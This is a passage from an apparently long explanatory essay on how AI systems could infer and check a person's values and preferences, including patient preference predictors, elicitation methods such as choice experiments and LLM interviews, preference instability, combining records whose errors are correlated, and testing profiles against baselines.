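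Both sides of this dispute overstate the accuracy reported in the interview study by Park and colleagues. Earp and colleagues cite it as showing that a model can predict attitudes and values with about 85% accuracy, and Marchegiani treats a figure of 84% as the share of preferences the model got right. In the original version of the study, the figure was the model's score divided by how consistently participants repeated their own answers two weeks later, so the share of answers the model got right was lower. Marchegiani is correct that the study put the interview into the prompt and used no fine-tuning, which makes it poor evidence for a fine-tuned P4. She also argues that years of emails wouldn't fit into a prompt, but that depends on how much text a model can read, and a search tool like her own would shorten the text anyway.

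Bioethics Today's *Ethical Complexities in Utilizing Artificial Intelligence for Surrogate Decision Making* raises the separate problem of which data the predictions should rest on, and asks whether even the best data would make them accurate. People present themselves differently on social media, and few have written anything there about ventilators. The developers now rely less on such traces. *P4 (Personalised Patient Preference Predictor)*, a page from NUS Medicine at the National University of Singapore, describes a system that learns from a person's answers to structured scenarios and shows which values lead to each recommendation. The page reports 86.7% agreement between participants and an early prototype, but gives neither the number of participants nor a baseline. The figure may rest on very few people, since 13 out of 15 is 86.7% and the page cites the 15-person study by Sim and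 colleagues.

### Whether a correct prediction is enough

Even if a predictor were right about Ruth every time, some critics would object to letting it decide, because respecting someone's autonomy means more than giving them what they would have picked. Funer and Hempeler draw on an argument by the philosophers Buchanan and Brock that an advance directive is a decision by the patient as well as evidence of what the patient wants, in the way that signing a will disposes of property. An accurate prediction that Ruth would leave her house to her sister doesn't make her sister the owner.

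This is a good reason to put a directive above a prediction. It gives less guidance when there is no directive, since the sister's guess isn't an act of Ruth's will either. Funer and Hempeler accept that predictors may be useful in that case, and ask developers to put as much effort into helping people write directives as into building predictors.

Other critics accept that a prediction can show respect but care about how it was reached. A model could be right by luck, or for reasons that Ruth would reject. Earp and colleagues agree that autonomy involves more than satisfying preferences, but they think respect for it comes in degrees. On that view, a prediction based on Ruth's own reasons is better than one based on her age, and both may be better than ignoring what she would have wanted.

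Patients may also have preferences about how decisions are made for them. *Should Artificial Intelligence-Based Patient Preference Predictors Be Used for Incapacitated Patients?* (Refolo, Sacchini and colleagues, 2025) describes a survey of 1,169 people in which 78.9% supported using a predictor if they lost the ability to decide after a car accident, and 15.2% opposed it. Using a predictor for Ruth would follow her wishes about the process if she supports it, but would override them if she opposes it, even if it predicted her treatment choice perfectly. Someone could ask her in advance whether she would want one used.

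Using a predictor could affect relatives too. *Surrogate Perspectives on Patient Preference Predictors* cites a study in which a third of surrogates for intensive care patients developed symptoms of post-traumatic stress, as did nearly 82% of those who had made end-of-life decisions. Sharing the decision with a predictor might ease that burden, but it could also add to it if Ruth's sister was confident until the predictor gave a different answer, or if the hospital felt obliged to follow its prediction.

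### Confirming the prediction

An AI can check most predictions about Ruth by waiting to see what she does. But when it predicts what treatment she would want while she can't decide, there may never be an answer to compare the prediction with. Earp and colleagues describe how this can happen. Ruth may have left no record of what she wanted, and she can't be asked now. If doctors withhold treatment and she dies, nobody can ask her later. If they treat her and she recovers, she may answer differently than she would have before, because the illness has changed her.

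Asking survivors whether an AI made the right medical decision for them is a biased test. Ars Technica's *Should an AI copy of you help decide if you live or die?* describes a plan to check an AI's decisions against what patients say after they recover. But some patients change their preferences after life-saving treatment because they now know what to expect. *Predicting patient reported outcome measures*, a review of related prediction methods, warns of hindsight bias and notes that only a minority of patients regret their treatment. The test also leaves out everyone who died, so a predictor that always recommended treatment could look excellent, because most survivors would be glad to be alive.

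Earp and colleagues recommend instead that surrogates and machines predict the same people's answers to hypothetical scenarios. Where possible, researchers would also include patients who were close to losing capacity, and compare predictions from older records with what those patients said shortly before they lost it. This would show whether Ruth's sister or the machine is usually more accurate, but it wouldn't establish what Ruth would want after her stroke.

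Patients can also check the AI's predictions themselves while they are still able to. Ballantyne and Style suggest having the predictor fill in a draft advance directive for the person to correct and approve, an idea Earp and colleagues welcome. If Ruth crossed out "no ventilator" and wrote "two weeks, then stop", her sister would have an instruction to follow, and the AI would learn that it had misjudged what she was willing to go through.

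## Asking the person targeted questions

Ruth's correction, "two weeks, then stop", covers one situation and doesn't settle whether she would want three weeks on a ventilator if that offered a good chance of recovery. Even extensive records seldom address the exact choice an AI has to make. In *What a One-Hour Interview Does Not Tell an LLM About You*, Su, Liu and Hu (2026) had a language model interview 46 adults about their lives for about an hour each, then asked them to answer 25 dilemmas. A second model compared 17 of the dilemmas with every transcript, without seeing anyone's answers. It found relevant evidence in 52% of the 782 pairings, but the transcript contained an explicit statement about that kind of situation in only nine.

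An AI can ask for what is missing. Using the answers as evidence assumes that a question reveals a preference and doesn't create one.

### Paired choices and trade-off weights

If someone asked Ruth how much she values recovery compared with avoiding weeks on a ventilator, she would probably give a vague answer. In a discrete choice experiment, researchers ask her to choose between specific options instead. They pick a few features, called attributes, and several levels for each. For Ruth, these could be time on the ventilator (one, two or four weeks) and the chance of living at home again (10%, 30% or 50%). They combine the levels into options and show her two at a time. In a useful pair, each option is better on one attribute, because almost everyone would choose an option that was better on both.

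The model behind the analysis is the noisy-choice rule with the reward split into parts:

ln(chance of A ÷ chance of B) = w₁ × (difference in weeks) + w₂ × (difference in chance of going home)

*On The Stability of Moral Preferences* (Boerstler, Keswani and colleagues, 2024) uses the same kind of formula for choices about who should receive a kidney. A computer estimates the weights by searching for those that make the person's actual answers most probable.

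Suppose Ruth's weights are −0.3 for each extra week and +0.6 for each extra ten percentage points. Four weeks with a 50% chance scores −0.9 + 1.2 = 0.3 relative to one week with a 30% chance, so she would choose the longer treatment about 57% of the time. The ratio of the weights means that ten percentage points are worth two weeks to her. If she answered more consistently, both weights would be further from zero, but their ratio would stay the same.

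The AI can now predict Ruth's choice between combinations she never saw. But a weighted sum can't represent a strict limit, so the formula is wrong for her if "two weeks, then stop" means that no chance of recovery would justify a third week. The AI should test this with a pair in which a long stay offers excellent odds of recovery.

Real options also differ in far more than two ways. *From Weights to Words* (Wojtowicz, Nayak and Andreas, 2026) gives the example of a student who chooses Brown University over Penn State. People assume the reason was something like small classes, but a standard statistical model gives equal credit to every difference it can represent, including alphabetical order. The paper's method prompts a language model for reasons to choose each option, condenses them into ten named dimensions, such as privacy and tradition, and estimates a person's weights on only those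 dimensions. With 20 choices per person, the named dimensions predicted held-out choices better than ten arbitrary ones, by 8.1 percentage points for moral dilemmas and 6.8 for films.

Some participants could also read and correct a written description of what the model inferred from each choice. The table shows how much their corrections changed accuracy.

| What participants could do | Moral dilemmas | Films |
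|---|---|---|
| Keep or remove each inference | +4.5 points | −0.7 points |
| Change how strongly it applied | +2.3 points | +2.6 points |

The 0.7-point drop is too small to distinguish from no change. But the participants in that group clearly preferred the summary of their tastes that included their corrections, even though it predicted their choices no better. Ruth could likewise approve a corrected profile that is no more accurate than the old one.

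### Choosing the next question

Ruth will not answer hundreds of questions, so the AI should ask the ones that would teach it most. Expected information gain is a standard measure of this:

expected information gain = uncertainty now − average uncertainty after the answer

If two hypotheses have probabilities p and 1 − p, the uncertainty in bits is −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p). It is 1 bit when the hypotheses are equally likely and 0 when one is certain.

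Ruth's diary left two explanations for her late nights. She may want time to herself, or she may want to watch the series. Suppose the AI considers them equally likely and can ask one of two questions.

| Question | Chance of yes if she wants time to herself | Chance of yes if she wants the series | Uncertainty after the answer | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Would a quiet evening without television do just as well? | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.47 bits | 0.53 bits |
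| Do you look forward to having the house quiet? | 0.6 | 0.4 | 0.97 bits | 0.03 bits |

If Ruth says yes to the question about television, the probability that she wants time to herself rises from 0.5 to 0.9, and if she says no, it falls to 0.1. Either answer reduces the AI's uncertainty from 1 bit to 0.47 bits, a gain of 0.53 bits. The AI would need at least 19 questions as weak as the other one to learn as much.

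After each answer, the AI updates its probabilities and recalculates the gains. VISTA chose its survey questions in a similar way. The method also works for matters of taste. In *Efficient Personalization of Generative User Interfaces* (2026), participants wrote down what kinds of interface they liked and also chose between pairs of designs picked by an algorithm. Designs selected using their choices won more comparisons than designs selected using their written descriptions. *Inference-Time Personalized Alignment with a Few User Preference Queries* (2025) reports that a method using 10 to 20 questions showed benefits with simulated users, and that these carried over to real people choosing between answers about food and between images.

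The calculation is only as accurate as the probabilities it assumes. If Ruth would say that a quiet evening is just as good whether or not that's true for her, because it sounds healthier, her answer is almost no evidence of what she values, but the AI would still become 90% sure. *On the Pros and Cons of Active Learning for Moral Preference Elicitation* (2024) concludes that the benefit of selecting moral questions in this way depends on the modelling assumptions and on how much people's answers vary. Even a question that would reveal a lot about Ruth isn't worth asking if the AI would do the same thing whatever she said.

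### Language models as interviewers

In a discrete choice experiment, someone has to list the attributes in advance, but a language model can write questions as it goes and ask about things nobody listed. Li, Tamkin and colleagues (2023) tested this with 388 people and GPT-4 in *Eliciting Human Preferences with Language Models*. The topics were which articles people would like to read, which email addresses a website should accept, and when it is ethical to steal a loaf of bread. GPT-4 questioned participants for five minutes. Some got questions about example cases, some got yes/no questions, and some got open questions. A comparison group instead wrote a paragraph about their preferences. GPT-4 then estimated how likely each person was to say yes to new cases.

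The yes/no questions led to better predictions than the written paragraphs on all three subjects, though the study was too small to establish this for stealing bread. Participants generally found answering questions no more demanding than writing, and often less demanding. Questions about specific cases can also reveal what a general rule leaves out. One participant wrote that email addresses should end in .com or .co.uk, then accepted one ending in .edu.

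Su and colleagues' hour-long interviews were much less successful. Their interviewer asked ten questions about general areas of life and three to five follow-ups based on the person's answers. GPT-5 then predicted the person's choices in the 25 dilemmas.

| What GPT-5 knew about the person | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 39.2% |
| The full interview | 40.0% |
| Not used: the most common answer among the other participants | 40.7% |

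With 46 people, the study was too small to rule out a benefit of up to about three percentage points. Tailored follow-ups were also no better than four fixed ones among the 26 people who answered both. Su and colleagues cite a preregistered study in which digital twins built from adaptive AI interviews likewise predicted marketing ratings no better than twins built from fixed questionnaires.

The interviews mostly lacked the information needed to predict people's choices. For 85% of the wrong predictions, the model that checked the transcripts found nothing that favoured the person's actual choice. When it did find relevant evidence, the favoured option matched the person's answer 35% of the time, compared with 48% for the most common answer. The interviews did help GPT-5 guess people's Myers-Briggs personality types. People had described what they were like but hadn't said what they would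 give up when two obligations conflicted.

This probably explains much of the difference between the two studies. Compared with asking nothing, five minutes of questions about stealing bread improved predictions about stealing bread, while an hour of questions about someone's life did not improve predictions about unrelated dilemmas. To learn what Ruth would accept on a ventilator, an AI should ask about ventilators. The questions may have to be very close to the decision, because Su and colleagues' fixed follow-ups about things like a forced compromise didn't help either.

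### Value profiles

After many questions, an AI has a long list of answers that Ruth would struggle to check. Sorensen, Mishra and colleagues (2025), in *Value Profiles for Encoding Human Variation*, compress such lists into short descriptions. One language model reads some of a person's judgements, such as which comments they consider hateful, and describes the values that would explain them. Another model predicts the person's other judgements from that description alone.

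To measure what survives the compression, Sorensen and colleagues compare how much the description and the original examples each reduce the prediction error:

share preserved = (error with no information − error with the profile) ÷ (error with no information − error with the examples)

The error here is a score that penalizes confident wrong predictions most. If the error were 1.00 with no information, 0.90 with the examples and 0.93 with the profile, the examples would reduce it by 0.10 and the profile by 0.07, so the profile would preserve 70% of the improvement.

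The best profiles, written by Gemini 1.5 Pro, preserved over 70% of the usable information in each of the four large datasets, which covered political opinions, hate speech, toxic chatbot conversations and moral judgements. This figure measures how much information the profiles kept, not how accurate the predictions were, so if Ruth's examples reveal little about her, her profile will reveal even less. The profiles were more informative than demographics except for political opinions, where party affiliation was already a strong clue.

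Some of this information was not very specific to each person. For political opinions and toxicity, Sorensen and colleagues got about the same results by assigning each person one of eight shared profiles as by giving everyone their own. The shared profiles did less well for moral judgements, where people's values varied more. The main advantage for Ruth is that she could read her profile and object to it, though the film study suggests that her approval would not guarantee better predictions.

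### Answers that depend on the question

Ruth may not have a settled preference about ventilators before someone asks. She may work out her answer only then, and how the question is asked can affect it.

Lichtenstein and Slovic (1971), in *Reversals of Preference Between Bids and Choices in Gambling Decisions*, demonstrated this with pairs of bets like these:

| Bet | Chance of winning | Chance of losing | Average result |
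|---|---|---|---|
| Safer | 99% chance of $4 | 1% chance of losing $1 | +$3.95 |
| Riskier | 33% chance of $16 | 67% chance of losing $2 | +$3.94 |

Students chose between the bets in six such pairs and later named the lowest price at which they would sell each bet. Students who preferred the safer bet should have asked more for it, but 127 of the 173 asked more for the riskier bet in every pair where they had chosen the safer one. Carelessness would have produced errors in both directions, yet 83% of the students never chose the riskier bet and then asked more for the safer one. Lichtenstein and Slovic argue that people setting a price start from the amount they could win and don't reduce it enough for the poor odds. Their later paper, *Response-Induced Reversals of Preference in Gambling*, reports the same reversals among casino patrons in Las Vegas.

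People may also fail to notice when someone changes their answer, an effect known as choice blindness. In *Failure to detect mismatches between intention and outcome*, Johansson, Hall and colleagues (2005) asked people which of two faces was more attractive, then sometimes used a card trick to hand them the other one and asked why they had chosen it. According to *Self-Relevance Does Not Moderate Choice Blindness in Adolescents and Children*, participants missed 87% of the swaps at the time. Some justified their choice with features that only the swapped-in face had.

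Hall, Johansson and Strandberg (2012), in *Lifting the Veil of Morality*, found that people can also miss changes to their stated moral opinions. They asked 160 people in a park to rate their agreement with 12 moral statements, then secretly reversed the meaning of two statements with a glued slip of paper and asked people to explain their ratings. 69% accepted at least one reversed opinion as their own, and many argued for it coherently. People with stronger opinions on a statement noticed the change more often, but even ratings at the ends of the scale went uncorrected 31% of the time.

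If an AI recorded Ruth's answer wrongly and read it back to her, she might therefore confirm it and argue well for it. Her view could even change to match the mistake. *Manipulation Detection and Preference Alterations in a Choice Blindness Paradigm* (Taya, Gupta and colleagues, 2014) describes earlier findings that people's liking for the swapped-in option increased immediately afterwards.

People's answers can change even when nobody tricks them. Boerstler and colleagues asked people which of two patients should receive a kidney and repeated some of the pairs in up to ten sessions over two weeks. When nearly everyone agreed about a pair, individuals almost never changed their answer. For controversial pairs, they gave an answer other than their usual one around 10–18% of the time. Haste doesn't seem to explain this, since these answers took longer on average in the larger study, which had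 52 people.

In the larger study, statistical models fitted to two different sessions with the same person agreed on 79.6% of all possible pairs of patients, while models of two different people agreed on 73.4%. Fitting a model to just 60 answers causes some of this disagreement, since even models of a perfectly consistent decision rule agreed only 88.6% of the time. Still, one session with Ruth might describe her on another day only slightly better than it describes a stranger.

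People's answers changed most when they gave the two patients nearly equal priority. This is a problem for an AI that chooses its questions carefully, because it needs those close choices to determine a person's trade-offs precisely.

Talking to an AI can shift answers as well. In *Deflecting the Value Compass*, Rahman, Sadek and Desai (2026) asked 200 Americans to advise people facing dilemmas. Some first discussed the dilemma with ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini for up to ten minutes, while others read a fixed AI-written text. Although the chatbots had instructions not to recommend anything or promote any values, people who had chatted put 0.31 to 0.43 points more weight on personal interests, relative to social ones, on Schwartz's questionnaire. The difference nearly vanished by the next task. Li and colleagues found no such effect from their interviews, but they compared people's verdicts on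 specific cases, with only 20 to 30 people in each group.

### Separating stable answers from unstable ones

Almost everyone in the kidney study was consistent when the choice was clear to them, so these findings don't show that people have no preferences. An AI can try to find out which of Ruth's answers are stable by repeating questions, changing how it asks them and asking for her reasons, each of which can reveal a different problem.

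Asking the same question several times reduces the effect of random variation. If Ruth gives her usual answer 86% of the time, and her answers on different days are independent, the majority of three answers will match it 95% of the time. If she gives it only 60% of the time, the majority will match it 65% of the time. Asking again on a day when she hasn't been talking to a chatbot should also help with temporary shifts like the one Rahman and colleagues found.

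Repeating a question doesn't remove a bias that the question causes every time. In another of Lichtenstein and Slovic's experiments, 14 students played for real money and considered each choice and each price three times, with reminders of their earlier answers. Eleven still reversed their preferences at least once.

Varying the question can expose such a bias. If Ruth prefers one treatment in a direct choice but rates the other higher when she sees them separately, her answer depends on how the AI asks, and the AI still has to decide which answer to use. It could show her the conflict, as Lichtenstein and Slovic did with 11 of the students. Six changed an answer after a little persuasion, and three more did so only after hearing how someone could exploit their inconsistency to take their money. Two refused, insisting that both answers reflected their feelings. The interviewers pressed harder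 as they went on, so the revised answers may partly reflect the pressure. If Ruth can't resolve the conflict, the AI could reasonably rely on the question that most resembles the decision, which is the direct choice when it has to choose between two treatments.

Reasons are the least reliable test of stability, since people in the choice-blindness studies gave good reasons for opinions they had just rejected. They are more useful for making predictions that the AI can check. If Ruth says she would refuse a fourth week because she fears becoming dependent, she should be more willing to accept it when full independence is likely afterwards, and the AI can ask her about that case. Wojtowicz and colleagues' results suggest that this sometimes works, since letting people keep or remove the model's explanations of their choices improved predictions for moral dilemmas but not for films.

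None of these studies tested the three methods together, so it is unclear how much instability would remain. But varying answers are also informative. Suppose Ruth always refuses a fourth week when her chance of going home is 10%, always accepts it at 70%, and changes her mind from day to day at 40%. The AI can act on her answers at 10% and 70%. At 40% it should record that she is undecided, because she may consider the two options about equally good.

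## Combining records that disagree

Ruth's answers to the AI's questions may contradict her questionnaire, her viewing log, her diary or her sister's report. Combining everything into one estimate is the simplest response, but it assumes that every record is a noisy measurement of the same thing, which is badly wrong for some conflicts.

### Adding a survey to an interview

Park and colleagues collected both an interview and a survey from each of 1,052 Americans, so their study is a good test of what a second record adds. Their AI interviewer followed a script from the American Voices Project, a sociological interview study. The script began with the person's life story, covered work, health, money and politics, and ended with a question about what the person valued most. Besides the 99 scripted questions, the interviewer asked about 82 follow-ups on average, and people spoke about 6,500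 words in reply.

Claude Opus 5.5 predicted each person's survey answers from their interview transcript, their other survey answers or both, trying to answer up to four questions at a time as that person would. Park and colleagues left out 27 survey questions that were nearly the same as interview questions. The table shows the gap from a baseline of five demographic facts (age, gender, race, ideology and party).

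| What the model knew | Correct answers | Share of the gap closed |
|---|---|---|
| Five demographic facts | 60.42% | 0% |
| Other survey answers | 69.29% | 46% |
| Interview | 69.44% | 47% |
| Interview and survey answers | 72.77% | 65% |
| Not a model: the person, two weeks later | 79.53% | 100% |

An earlier version of the study, *Generative Agent Simulations of 1,000 People*, gave its results as percentages of people's own consistency. The scores were 83% for interviews, 82% for surveys, 86% for both and 74% for demographics. Using both closed 46% of the gap between the demographics score and 100%, compared with 35% for interviews alone and 31% for surveys alone.

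Combining the records also made the predictions more specific to the individual. With either record alone, the simulations matched a prediction from demographics slightly more often (72%) than they matched the person (69%). With both, they matched the person 73% of the time and the demographic prediction 69%. The Columbia twins stayed closer to the demographic prediction even with full survey records.

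### Why the second record added less

Adding survey answers raised accuracy by 8.9 points when the model had only demographics, but by 3.3 points when it already had the interview. Some of the drop is unavoidable, since the interview had left fewer errors to correct. The records also overlap. Opus 5.5 read 200 of the transcripts and judged that they stated or implied the answers to 41% of the survey questions. In a similar check, people's other survey answers stated or implied the answers to 55%.

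Interviews produced better predictions about work, religion and well-being, while surveys produced better predictions about attitudes. The transcripts of the two-hour interviews stated or implied the answers to 70% of the questions about facts and behaviour, but only 24% of those about social and moral attitudes. That is a serious gap if an AI is using them to infer someone's values.

Part of the survey's contribution may have come from how people happened to answer that day. When Park and colleagues scored the predictions against answers people gave two weeks later, adding the survey to the interview gained only 2.2 points. People probably answer the questions in one session in a similar mood and use the scale in a similar way. Surveys also work best when they include questions similar to the one the model has to predict. In the study's first version, Park and colleagues withheld all questions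 in the same category as the one being predicted. Models given the remaining answers reached 76% of people's own consistency, compared with 85% for models given interviews.

More of the same record adds even less. When Park and colleagues randomly deleted 80% of each transcript, accuracy fell only from 69.4% to 67.1%, so a fifth of the interview provided about three quarters of its benefit. Replacing GPT-4o with Opus 5.5 raised accuracy by about four points, more than adding the second record did. An open-weight model that had also trained on other participants' answers to the same questions reached 75.2% with both records. Ruth's existing records may therefore contain information that her AI isn't using, and another two hours of interviews would be an inefficient way to make up for that.

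In the economic games, adding the second record did not raise the correlation above the weak 0.11 reached with interviews alone. None of the 200 transcripts included a statement of how the person would play, and Opus 5.5 found a basis for inferring it in only 5.5% of cases. Combining two records helps little when neither contains much information about the choice. Park and colleagues suggest adding observed behaviour, which would at least be a different kind of evidence.

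### When records share their errors

Suppose that Ruth's questionnaire and diary each give an estimate of how much she values health, and that each has an error variance of 1. Error variance is the average squared distance between the estimate and the truth. If r is the correlation between the two errors, the average of the two estimates has this error variance:

error variance of the average = (1 + r) ÷ 2

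If the errors are independent, r is 0 and averaging halves the error variance to 0.5. But the diary and the questionnaire both depend on Ruth's picture of herself. If she likes to think she looks after her health, she will rank health highly in the questionnaire and regret her late nights in the diary. If r is 0.6, the error variance falls only to 0.8. Averaging ten such self-reports would reduce it to 0.64, and adding more could never bring it below 0.6.

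A less accurate record can therefore be more useful if its errors differ from those of the record the AI already has. The table uses only invented inputs, and it gives the record from Ruth's sister twice the error variance of the questionnaire. The last column shows the result when the AI weights the two records as well as possible. If the sister's errors are independent of the questionnaire's, the best weights are two thirds for the questionnaire and one third for the sister.

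| Added to the questionnaire | Its error variance | Correlation between errors | Combined error variance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | | | 1.00 |
| Diary | 1 | 0.6 | 0.80 |
| Sister, reporting what she has seen | 2 | 0 | 0.67 |
| Sister, partly repeating what Ruth has told her | 2 | 0.3 | 0.85 |

The sister is more useful than the diary if she reports what she has seen herself, but less useful if she partly repeats Ruth's own account. An AI should therefore ask her about events she witnessed before asking for her opinion. A viewing log can also add something, because Ruth's self-image doesn't affect when an episode starts, though it may affect what she chooses to watch.

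The AI can't calculate r from the records alone, because that would require knowing Ruth's true values. A diary and a questionnaire may agree because both are accurate or because Ruth flattered herself in the same way in both. The AI has to estimate r from how the records were made, such as whether the same person produced both and for the same audience. If it assumes r is 0 when it is 0.6, it will calculate an error variance of 0.5 when the true variance is 0.8.

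### When averaging gives the wrong answer

The calculation also assumes that both records approximate one right answer. Suppose the questionnaire suggests that health matters to Ruth at 6 out of 6, and an AI infers a 2 from her late nights. The average is 4, so the AI concludes that she cares moderately about her health. It might then move her check-up for a minor meeting and nag her about bedtime. But Ruth may refuse to give up check-ups and be quite willing to give up an hour's sleep, in which case the average understates how much she values check-ups and overstates how much she values sleep.

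Before explaining a conflict, the AI should check that the records are about Ruth, since her nephew may have watched the cartoons, or an episode may have started while she slept. If they are, four explanations are worth testing. The tests below are a proposal based on the evidence on each kind of record.

| Explanation | Test | Result that would support it | What the AI should then do |
|---|---|---|---|
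| She has changed | Put the records in date order and repeat an old question | The older records agree with one another, and her new answer agrees with the recent ones | Use the recent records |
| She acts differently in different roles | Sort the records by setting, such as work or family | The conflict disappears within each setting | Use records from the setting of the decision |
| The behaviour is a lapse | Ask her on several rested days, and offer a limit she can set in advance | She still regrets the behaviour and chooses the limit | Help her keep to the limit |
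| Her self-image is wrong | Ask her to estimate her behaviour before she sees the log, then compare her predictions of her next choices with those of people who know her | Her estimate is far off, and the others predict better | Rely less on her self-descriptions on that subject |

None of these results is conclusive. A busy month can look like a change, so the AI needs several entries from each period. Her messages may differ between relationships because of the topic or her duties, as Koo and colleagues found, even if her priorities are the same throughout.

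The last two explanations are easy to confuse because in both, Ruth says one thing and does another, but they differ in whether she knows it. If she correctly says that she stays up late four nights a week and wishes she didn't, that points to a lapse. If she thinks it is one night a week, her picture of herself is wrong, though she may still value health as much as she says and be dismayed by the real figure. The AI should show her the figure and see what she does over the following weeks. Her immediate explanation is weaker evidence, given the results of the choice-blindness experiments.

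Several explanations can be true at once. When none fits, the AI should keep both records, mark the conflict as unresolved and ask Ruth when a decision depends on it.

### Applying the tests to Ruth

The sister's claim that work has *always* come first covers many years, so the AI asks her for examples. Suppose they all date from when Ruth was supporting her parents, and Ruth has since turned down a promotion to avoid longer hours. That would suggest work no longer comes first for her, so the AI should give the sister's report less weight in decisions about Ruth's life now. It should still keep the report, because Ruth might put work first again if someone came to depend on her income.

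Ruth moved her check-up for a budget meeting on 10 March, which seems to support her sister. But on 21 March, after three good nights' sleep, she wrote that she minded putting it off. The AI doesn't need to average what she did under pressure with what she later judged. It should leave the new appointment alone, or ask her before moving it.

To interpret Ruth's late nights, the AI asks her to guess how often she watches television past midnight. Suppose she correctly says four nights a week, so she isn't deceiving herself about how often it happens. On two afternoons when she is rested, the AI then offers to switch the television off at midnight, and she declines both times because she wants the time to herself. This suggests the late nights aren't a lapse, though she could still be defending a habit. A cautious AI would turn off autoplay and play another episode only when she asked for one.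 That leaves the choice with her and makes the log better evidence, because she would have asked for every late episode it records.

The AI's notes could look like this:

| Date | Source and setting | Entry | Use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Years ago | Sister, when Ruth was supporting her parents | Put work first | Only if her circumstances become similar |
| 10 March | Diary, tired | Moved the check-up for a budget meeting | Weak evidence for work over health |
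| 21 March | Diary, rested | Minds having put off the check-up | Ask before moving it again |
| April | Two conversations, rested | Declined a midnight switch-off | Play an episode if she asks |

A profile that stored only "health: 4 out of 6" would have left out the dates and settings, and the AI couldn't recover them when Ruth's circumstances changed.

### Learning shorter descriptions

Years of dated entries would be long, and an AI may need a shorter description for everyday decisions. Park and colleagues found that accuracy fell only slightly, from 69.4% with the full transcript to 68.7% when a language model turned each interview into bullet points. Accuracy was much lower, at 61.6%, when the interviews were compressed into lists of numbers and given to a conventional classifier. A classifier given only the five demographic facts did about as well. Some of the drop may be due to the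 classifier, which couldn't reason about what people had said as a language model can.

*Learning User Representations to Improve Simulation Fidelity* (Mehri, Laban and colleagues, 2026) presents a model trained to write such descriptions. The first part of each description covers what the person wanted in a particular conversation, and the second covers how they tend to behave across conversations. In a description of Ruth, "wants to move an appointment because of a budget meeting" would go in the first part, so an AI would be less likely to mistake it for a lasting priority.

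The method tests a description by trying to recreate the conversation it came from. One model writes the description, and another uses it to play the person in a new conversation with an AI assistant. A third compares the result with the original and explains what the description missed, so that the first model can revise it. On a scale from 1 to 10, the average resemblance score rose from 3.41 to 4.93 after one revision and to 6.10 after ten, with little improvement after the sixth. Mehri and colleagues then trained a small model on revised descriptions, which learned to write better ones than GPT-5.5 without needing the feedback.

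A description can score well in this test by including more details of the conversation it has to recreate. Mehri and colleagues report that their trained model's descriptions also improved simulations of new tasks and helped to distinguish users across conversations, so the gain doesn't come only from copying. But the simulated behaviour is mostly how people phrase requests and respond to an assistant. A description could reproduce Ruth's impatience with long answers and contain nothing about what she would give up for her health. The model also writes each description from a single conversation, so its account of how Ruth generally behaves is a guess from one occasion. To use the method for values, researchers would need to build descriptions from records from different times and settings, and test them on choices in which Ruth's values conflict.

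## How to check that an inferred profile is right

Ruth could agree with every line of the AI's notes about her and still find that it had moved her check-up against her wishes. Checking a profile takes several steps, and their order matters because someone who has seen the results can nearly always find a claim that fits those results.

1. Write down the claim and the decisions it will serve.
2. Before building the profile, set aside some later records and some unfamiliar situations, as well as random answers.
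3. Score the AI and four baselines on the same hidden answers.
4. Compare the profile with at least two kinds of evidence about Ruth.
5. Check that the AI can tell one value from another.
6. Have Ruth pick her profile out of several and then correct it.
7. Decide when the AI must ask before acting, and set a date for the next check.

### Claims that could turn out false

"Ruth would rather keep a medical appointment than go to a routine meeting" is easier to test than "Ruth values her health", which is almost impossible to test because no single choice would contradict it. The more specific claim could turn out false, and it also helps the AI decide whether it may move her appointments without asking. The tester should write down in advance what would count against the claim, such as Ruth giving up two of her next five appointments for routine meetings.

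Hiding answers at random makes the test easiest to pass, because the AI has seen Ruth's other answers from the same evening, probably including some to similar questions. A harder test is to build the profile from records up to March and predict her choices from April to June. To test the profile in an unfamiliar situation, such as medical appointments, the tester removes every record about them, including diary entries where Ruth looks back on them.

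*HugAgent* (Li, Mo and colleagues, 2025) shows how much the choice of test matters. The benchmark, which appeared at the language-technology conference EMNLP in 2026, covers 54 people whom a chatbot interviewed about healthcare, surveillance cameras and housing zoning. In the test of current beliefs, models predicted, for example, whether a person thought more reliable technology would increase support for cameras. In the test of new situations, models predicted how a person's opinion would change if, say, operators kept the footage for only two days, and a prediction counted as correct if it was within one point on a five-point scale or two points on a ten-point scale.

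| Source of the prediction | Current beliefs | New situations |
|---|---|---|
| Random guessing | 51.9% | 43.1% |
| Most common answer | 65.8% | 58.2% |
| GPT-4o, demographics only | 58.5% | 39.8% |
| GPT-4o, the person's answers on another topic | 58.6% | 44.6% |
| GPT-4o, the person's answers on the same topic | 74.7% | 63.1% |
| Best score by any model | 77.6% | 68.6% |
| The person, two weeks later | 84.8% | 85.7% |

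The best models closed 62% of the gap between guessing the most common answer and matching people's own consistency on current beliefs, but only 38% on new situations. The consistency figures come from just 13 people. The models date from 2025 or earlier, so current ones may do better.

What people had said about one topic did little to predict their views on another. An AI that had learned about Ruth from conversations about work could therefore do well on hidden questions about work and still be bad at predicting how she makes medical decisions.

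More interview material did not reliably help either. Going from five questions and answers to the full interview raised accuracy on current beliefs by 5.2 points, but with a wide margin of error. On new situations, accuracy stayed within one point of its level with five questions and answers. In one experiment on the surveillance questions, the researchers kept a person's first seven answers and replaced the rest with chat about the weather, and accuracy did not fall. Removing the first seven answers reduced accuracy sharply.

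### Four baselines

A high score can come from several things other than knowledge of Ruth, and each baseline rules out one of them.

| Baseline | What beating it shows |
|---|---|
| The average person's answer | The AI does better than it would by ignoring individual differences |
| A prediction from demographics | The AI has learned more than what people of her age, sex and income tend to choose |
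| The same model without records | The records helped, beyond the model's general knowledge |
| The same model with someone else's records | The records had to be Ruth's |

In the last of these, the swapped-records test, the tester gives the model a stranger's records as if they were Ruth's, then scores its predictions against Ruth's answers. When Li, Mo and colleagues did this with their participants, GPT-4o's accuracy on new situations fell from 63.1% to 39.3%, about what it achieved with demographics alone. The improvement with participants' own records had therefore come from information about the particular person, not just from a longer discussion of the topic.

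Testing a model with a stranger's records can make the person's own records look more useful than they are, because the stranger's records can mislead the model. In Xu and colleagues' VISTA study, the value model did 8.7 points better with the person's own numbers than with another person's, but only 6.2 points better than with no information. The 6.2-point gain is the safer estimate of what the records added. The stranger should also resemble the person in age, background and politics. Otherwise the AI could pass the test by picking up the person's demographics from the records.

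Leaving out any of the four is risky. On new situations, GPT-4o did 23 points better when given a person's answers than when given demographics alone, but only 5 points better than predicting the most common answer. Similarly, Peng and colleagues' twins did better than the model without records, but not clearly better than twins built from demographics.

### What to compare the profile with

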